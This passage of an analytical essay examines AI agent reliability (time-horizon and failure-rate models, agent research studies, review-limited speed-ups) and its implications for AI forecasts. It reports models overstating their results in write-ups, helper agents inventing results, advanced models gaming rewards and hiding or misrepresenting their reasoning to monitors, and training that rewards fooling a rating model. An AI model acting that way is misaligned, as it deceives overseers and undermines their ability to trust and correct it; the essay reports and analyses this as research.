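The agent therefore has an 80% success rate on tasks of length 0.32T and a 99% success rate on tasks of about 0.014T. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of less than nine minutes.

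T works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that this pattern would arise if a long task consisted of many smaller ones that all had to succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

The model also predicts how long high reliability will take. The 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach the current 50% horizon. That takes nearly four years if horizons double every seven months, and about two years if they double every four months.

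### How well the prediction fits

The model predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured figure was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, and 18% for GPT-5. The prediction was roughly right but somewhat optimistic about short tasks.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on:

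$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

Here s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is less than 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

The choice of curve matters little near 50% but a lot near 99%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curves give these estimates:

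| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| METR's curve with β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6.1 minutes |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The METR and Weibull curves that Ord compared fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of twenty. So it isn't safe to extrapolate from METR's results to work that needs 99% reliability.

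### Why a falling failure rate may be an illusion

A falling failure rate would be encouraging, because it would mean that an agent that gets through the first few hours of a task will probably finish. But the same data could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 16 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the rest. It completes 45% of four-hour tasks. Assuming a single constant rate for all tasks, we would expect it to complete 20% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 36%, because most of its successes are on the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

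Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't distinguish the two explanations, but that running the same task more than once can help. If each task has a constant failure rate, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task, for example, should equal the chance of succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. If the failure rate falls during a task, the matching task should be longer than two hours.

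In METR's data, the matching length for leading models was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Zhao found no evidence that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on, and some evidence against this for five leading models in the older data. The analysis assumes, among other things, that repeated runs don't share accidental causes of failure. In the newer data, the result is no longer statistically supported when Zhao uses only tasks that people actually timed. If risk does grow faster than task length, the cause may be that the agent's mistakes accumulate or that longer tasks are harder per minute. Testing the same task at several lengths could separate these explanations.

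The repeated runs do show that agents tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A 50% average success rate therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. Retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests, but a company that could tell in advance which tasks an agent handles well could give it only those.

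### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton group (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how predictable agents are, comparing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26. Such errors are another obstacle to measuring 99% reliability, since a perfect agent would fail a wrongly graded task.

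Each agent attempted each task five times. The group also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. From this it calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them scores whether the agent gets the same result each time:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2\hat p_i-1)^2$$

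Here N is the number of tasks and p̂<sub>i</sub> is the share of attempts at task i that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so an agent that never succeeds still gets a perfect consistency score.

Over 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had shown they could solve. They handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when only the wording of the request changed. Newer models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

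Newer models were also better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. But on GAIA, their confidence was no better than older models' at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some it was worse. A company needs confidence scores that make this distinction if it wants a person to review only the doubtful results.

The overall score makes progress look slower than many users would find it. Getting the same result each time counts for only a ninth of the score, while taking similar steps and using similar computing power together count for two ninths. The steps may matter to an auditor, but not to someone who only wants the right answer. The score also leaves out safety, which did improve. The poor consistency is still a problem, and it contrasts with the agreement between runs in METR's data. METR's tasks range from less than two minutes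 to more than four hours, so more of them are probably either trivial or hopeless for a given agent.

### Two research papers by agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on much longer work. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

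The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections, but the agents did all the engineering with only some logistical support. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Hallucination didn't cause the rejections. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The agents also reported negative results honestly, but they lacked judgement about which experiments would answer the question. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on artificial data, and concluded that no method of that kind could work.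 It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a new approach.

The system also checked quality by having a separate model review each finished draft as a conference reviewer would, and the agents could send drafts to outside AI review tools. Across 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewer model kept the agents from mistaking a bad paper for a good one, but it couldn't supply the better idea they needed.

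This is a small study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The paper acknowledges that some members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But prejudice probably doesn't explain the grades, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software had similar problems, although that agent overspent instead of underspending, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models may do better. It is also unclear how well the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper, because they saw only bad ones.

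### Research with and without a score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored task set by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agents tried to invent a training method that would match one developed by human researchers in a recent paper, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Fable's figure may understate what such a model can do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

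Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which would have misled a manager who read only the reports. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method, even though they already knew about it.

Agents did much better in an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026). The agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

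Models were much worse at choosing between research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Wang reran the test in November with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and they did no better than chance. Astra scored slightly below 50%, but with so few pairs that could be luck.

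Other recent tests of judgement had similar results. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

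### Does checking explain the difference?

Agents seem to do best at research when they can measure whether an idea works, probably for two reasons. First, developers can train a model by trial and error on problems that a computer can grade, but it is much harder to train a skill like choosing a research direction this way. Second, the agent can try many ideas and keep the best, as long as it doesn't cheat the measurement. Only the first reason applies to TASTE, where models made a choice without running any experiments.

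Epoch's experiment doesn't fit this pattern well, because the agents had a score to improve and still fell far short. Originality could explain this, since reducing a well-understood fault may only require combining known techniques well, while Epoch wanted a method as good as a new discovery. But originality can't explain the results on TASTE, where the proposals already existed, and neither can task length.

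The difference may be partly due to the choice of human comparison. Epoch compared its agents with a method that had already proved successful, and most human researchers trying to invent a training method would probably fall short of that too. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with a group of researchers' ideas, which probably included some that didn't work. Someone could separate these explanations by giving people and agents the same new problem, with the same budget, and counting how often each group succeeds.

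So far, being able to measure success seems to help a great deal but not to guarantee a discovery. This conclusion rests on a handful of experiments with different models, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much AI progress may not require open-ended research.

AI may already be speeding up research even though agents can't complete whole projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study which estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The estimate is compatible with the failed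 papers, because researchers who choose the questions and discard the bad results can get a lot of useful engineering from agents that would waste six days on their own.

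## What the evidence implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters can accept all of this evidence and still disagree, partly because they predict different things. Some predict what AI can do in a test, some what organisations will let it do, and others how much it will speed up research or economic growth. An agent that writes working software 95% of the time is very capable, but a bank may refuse to run it unsupervised, and may gain little if its programmers have to read everything the agent writes.

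### If errors only have to be cheap to catch

A model that is often wrong can still be very useful if its mistakes can be detected quickly. Suppose it solves a problem on one attempt in five, and an exact check takes 1% of the time a person would need to solve the problem. The model needs five attempts on average, so the checks take 5% of that time, and the work goes twenty times as fast. If each check took 20% of the time a person would need, the gain would disappear.

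Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much tools, checkers and similar additions are worth. If a model trained with computing power C reaches some score with an addition, and would have needed C′ to reach it without, the addition's "compute-equivalent gain" is

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing power. Learning to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computing power as Toolformer's original training. On a mathematics test, adding a program that rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the best improved results as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training computing power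 would, but each answer took about 200 times as much computing power to produce. Most of the additions studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing power.

These gains don't translate directly into reliability. An addition that raises a score from 40% to 60% may help as much as a large increase in training compute, but the system still gets 40% of the answers wrong. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an addition often helps in only one domain, whereas more training tends to help in many. Some of their examples, such as training on human feedback, change the model itself, so they aren't system-level mitigations.

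Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He expected a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027, an agent that could join a company, read its documents and complete projects lasting weeks. He argued that practical limits prevent models from using abilities they already have, and called the removal of these limits "unhobbling". On METR's tests, for example, further training, tools and better agent software raised the same underlying GPT-4 model's score from 5% to nearly 40%. He also allowed that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with expert chatbots.

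Developers have since removed many of the limits he listed. Agents now operate computers and work on a project for days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes large software projects that agents can often complete when verifying the result is easy and takes few resources. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more spectacular example. But reviewers rejected the agents' research papers, and in November none of the models that Epoch tested met the standard it expects of its employees. The successes therefore support the argument mainly for work that is easy to check with few resources.

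### The work behind each further nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he expects AI's effects to arrive more slowly. Around 2014 he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car and thought the product was close, but he still doesn't regard self-driving as finished. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. In Karpathy's experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work", and Tesla added two or three during his five years there. He expects similar delays wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including in serious software, where one security flaw can expose millions of people's data.

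This is compatible with rapid progress. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent's chance of failing a task of fixed length falls about tenfold when its time horizon grows tenfold. That takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if horizons double every four months. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the same reduction requires the horizon to grow about 46-fold, which takes 22 months. Going from 90% to 99.9% success on the same task would take between two and four years. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months for each tenfold reduction in failures.

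Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so moving a model into a new profession might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy answered that models still have many gaps. He added that people in remote centres help driverless cars, so the companies still rely on people, but out of sight. Claims about autonomous agents deserve the same scrutiny, because a company may have hired people to check and repair the agents' work.

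Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. For instance, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety-critical uses lag decades behind the inventions that make them possible.

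If this is right, a perfectly reliable model would remove only part of the delay. Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

Aschenbrenner replies that companies should need a lot of effort to fit imperfect systems into their work, but very little to take on an agent that behaves like a new colleague. Much of the economic value could then arrive suddenly. Patel similarly compares future AI with experienced immigrants, who find their place in an economy without anyone planning it. Both assume an agent that needs no more checking than a competent person. If an agent needs more, the company has to reorganise around the checking, and Kapoor and colleagues' slower timetable becomes more plausible.

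In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites studies that found little return on companies' spending on AI, and connects this with the unreliability he had warned about. He concedes that models may be improving, but says they "may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested".

That could be true even if AI has large effects, since investors could lose money on a technology that transforms the economy. Marcus also blames the developers' low profits on price wars between companies with similar products, and low prices benefit customers. The studies of customers' returns are more relevant to forecasts of AI's effects, though results from earlier models may not hold for current ones.

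### If training removes the weakness

Mitigations would matter less if the models stopped making the mistakes. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024 that "a small amount of RL" might teach models to notice and correct their own errors. RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by trial and error, rewarding results that pass a test. Reasoning models now do much of this self-correction. Hallucination on factual questions also fell largely because of training. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra prevented more bad outcomes than giving Sol a confirmation policy.

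Forecasters who expected AI's weaknesses to persist have often underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records had all expected slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

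However, these results mainly concern capability, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. The question could therefore soon become moot for an assistant that answers factual questions but remain open for an agent that has to work for a month without a serious mistake. It is even less likely to become moot for attacks, because attackers adapt.

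### How forecasting models count reliability

The leading forecasts have no separate variable for reliability and none for attackers. Aschenbrenner added up growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, then argued less formally about unhobbling. Reliability appears there only as one of the skills a future agent would have.

Other forecasts account for reliability through METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date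 forward by about six months.

The choice of success rate could matter more. Suppose replacing programmers requires 99% success on year-long tasks instead of 80%. Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about 22 times shorter than the 80% horizon, so it reaches a year about 18 months later. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 175 times shorter, and the delay is about two and a half years. A company with good checkers might not need 99% success, so mitigations could remove some of this delay.

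Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. A critic at METR found that changing one assumption about whether each doubling gets easier could move their model's date from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of 33. It predicts how much of AI research and development AI will do, so reliability matters only in deciding which work counts as automated.

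In August, Lifland and colleagues adopted another method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that the speed-up U was 2 at the time, that U − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. After t months,

$$U(t)=1+2^{t/5}$$

which reaches 20 after about 21 months, in May 2028. This method counts reliability indirectly, because every hour that programmers spend checking and repairing code lowers the speed-up. It also captures the benefit of a good checker, which a time horizon may miss. Its weakness is the data. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026, while METR's study measured only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own figures too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study.

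In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved their forecast earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relying heavily on METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance of happening by then under their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a strong reason not to assume that unreliable agents can't accelerate research. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and some of the group's other evidence comes from people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic.

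### Adversarial examples as a precedent for hallucination

Companies put image classifiers into wide use even though nobody had found a model-level fix for adversarial examples. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years and made very limited progress. He demonstrated this with a defence from a leading security conference. It correctly classified 92% of ordinary images, but only 5% of attacked images after he changed one character in the code of its creators' own attack. A 2014 forecast that companies would wait for a fix would have been badly wrong, and a similar forecast about hallucination may be wrong too.

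The comparison has several problems. Attacks on deployed image classifiers, such as the doctored road signs, have been rare, and most users don't want to fool a classifier. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who always succeeds. A model that hallucinates on 1% of requests would fail a hundred times as often, and would fail people who did nothing wrong. Blocking is also an acceptable response to an attack, but it leaves someone who asked an honest question without an answer.

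A single case also can't show how often unsolved weaknesses turn out to be tolerable. Even if only 5% were, one chosen at random would have a one in twenty chance of being tolerable. This case wasn't chosen at random, since people cite it because deployment went ahead. And companies deploying classifiers somewhere doesn't show that they deployed them everywhere they wanted to.

Adversarial examples are in one respect too pessimistic a precedent for hallucination. A defence against them has to withstand the worst input anyone can find, while a model can become much more truthful by making fewer mistakes on the questions people ordinarily ask. Carlini advised AI safety researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. Much of hallucination seems to be such a problem, which helps explain why training has reduced it faster than adversarial vulnerability.

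The precedent of image classifiers is also a poor guide to attacks on agents. Few people have a reason to attack a classifier that labels holiday photographs, but strangers have a reason to attack an agent that reads email and makes payments, and they can send the same message to thousands of agents. So the record of image classifiers shows that an unsolved weakness doesn't always prevent deployment, but it is little help in predicting which future uses people will tolerate.

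### When one model trains or checks another

Most users aren't attackers, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and McLean, FAR.AI, 2023) argues that this may stop being reassuring when AI systems train each other. Developers often train a main model to get higher scores from a helper model that rates its answers. If the helper gives high scores to some bad answers, training rewards the main model for finding them. The training process then acts like an attacker with an enormous number of attempts, even though nobody intends an attack.

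For this reason, Gleave and McLean worry most about helpers. A weakness in a helper can give the main model the wrong aims, whereas a main model with the right aims isn't necessarily dangerous even if outsiders can fool it. They see less risk in a helper that only inspects a finished model, since the main model then gets no reward for fooling the helper. But some pressure toward fooling it remains if developers keep changing the training until the model passes.

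Gleave and McLean doubt that better average performance alone will solve the problem. KataGo plays Go better than any person, yet researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere trained an opponent that beat it 97% of the time, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One objection is that KataGo has a known difficulty with positions that need careful counting, and that a generally competent system wouldn't have such gaps. Gleave and McLean find this plausible but are deeply uncertain about it.

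A 2023 forecast gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrived, 45% that someone would solve it afterwards, and 35% that no one ever would. "Solving" it meant only that attackers couldn't in practice cause a catastrophe. These estimates are subjective and nearly four years old. Still, they put 80% on transformative AI arriving without robustness, which suggests that the forecasters saw vulnerability more as a source of danger than as an obstacle to capability.

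In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) says that more capable models are getting better at gaming their rewards. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A forecast that relies on AI reviewers has to allow for this behavior, especially if developers train the model against the same reviewers that later monitor it.

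### How much review limits the speed-up

A simple calculation shows why cheap checking matters so much. Suppose AI produces work in negligible time, and people review a share u of it, spending a fraction r of the time they would have needed to do that part themselves. If the whole job would have taken a person time T, they now spend urT on it, so

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{ur}$$

If people review 40% of the work at a quarter of the original time, the job can go at most 10 times as fast. If they review 80% at half the original time, the limit is 2.5. Other combinations give these limits:

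| Share of work that people review | Review takes 5% of original time | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| 40% | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |

Rejected work lowers the limit further. If people have to redo a share f of the whole job from scratch, the limit becomes 1/(ur + f). Redoing 5% of the job lowers a limit of 10 to 6.7 and a limit of 2.5 to 2.2. Work that AI can't do has the same effect as work that people redo, so if a tenth of a job stays with people, the job can't go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is.

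Several of the earlier findings help estimate u. Lean lets mathematicians skip the steps of a proof and check only its statement, so u can be tiny. Utah's plan for acne prescriptions starts with a physician approving all of them and ends with a physician reviewing only a sample. A company could also review only the doubtful outputs if models could reliably identify them, which they can't yet. Cheating raises u because people then have to inspect work that has passed its tests. The threat of prompt injection also raises u when a company responds by having people approve an agent's payments and messages.

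The evidence on r varies even more. For a report whose sources take 100 minutes to check, r is about 10% if the report takes two working days to write, and well over 100% if an expert could write it in an hour. Software with a good test suite can be much quicker to check than to write. In medicine, r may be close to 100% when the most likely error is an omission.

Quick review doesn't help if the work is no good. Experts can read a research paper in far less time than it takes to do the research, so r was low for the agents' two NeurIPS papers. But both were clear rejections, so f was 1 and the limit falls below 1. The agents' engineering might still have saved time for someone with a better research plan.

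The same formula shows how demanding the forecasts are. A 20-fold speed-up in coding requires ur to be no more than 0.05, for instance if people review a fifth of the code and reviewing it takes a quarter as long as writing it would. If the average 4-fold speed-up reported by Anthropic's employees is accurate, ur is already at most 0.25 at Anthropic. METR's measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 hardly constrains ur, because a small speed-up could have many causes besides slow review.

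Smaller speed-ups also affect when later milestones arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before full automation. A better checker could therefore make the predicted date earlier, long before people stop reviewing the work.

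The formula limits output per hour of human work, so a company that can hire more reviewers could still finish sooner. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed security flaws suggests that good reviewers can be hard to find quickly. AI reviewers would lower u, provided they don't share the first model's errors and it can't learn to fool them. The formula also leaves out work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as searching thousands of small software projects for flaws. AI can be valuable for such work even if it replaces very little existing labour.

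### Capability that stays inside the company

The debate that Mills describes is the clearest sign that models can become more capable without being deployed. According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their strongest models can be safely released. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources say these are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how common these views are, but neither company denied the problem in its reply.

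Weak mitigations haven't stopped these models from being capable or kept companies from using them internally. Anthropic's unreleased research model found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used one such model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release, so safety concerns didn't prevent its release.

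Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. In early September, OpenAI announced a broad release but limited the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public got Astra later that month. Better safeguards and restricted access thus let OpenAI release the model after a short delay, when it might otherwise have withheld it, though most customers still couldn't use all of its capabilities.

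If AI laboratories keep their strongest models internal, forecasters who judge capability only by public products may underestimate it. They could also overestimate the economic effect by assuming that every business will soon have the same models. In that case, AI research may speed up well before accounting or medicine does. The laboratories might still sell narrower products built on those models, for science or office work, which would spread some of the benefit without giving the public full access.

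Models used only inside a company still need mitigations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Weak mitigations can therefore slow capability progress too, if a company decides it can't safely train or use its next model. The forecasts for 2027 leave out this possibility because they explicitly assume that nobody deliberately slows down.
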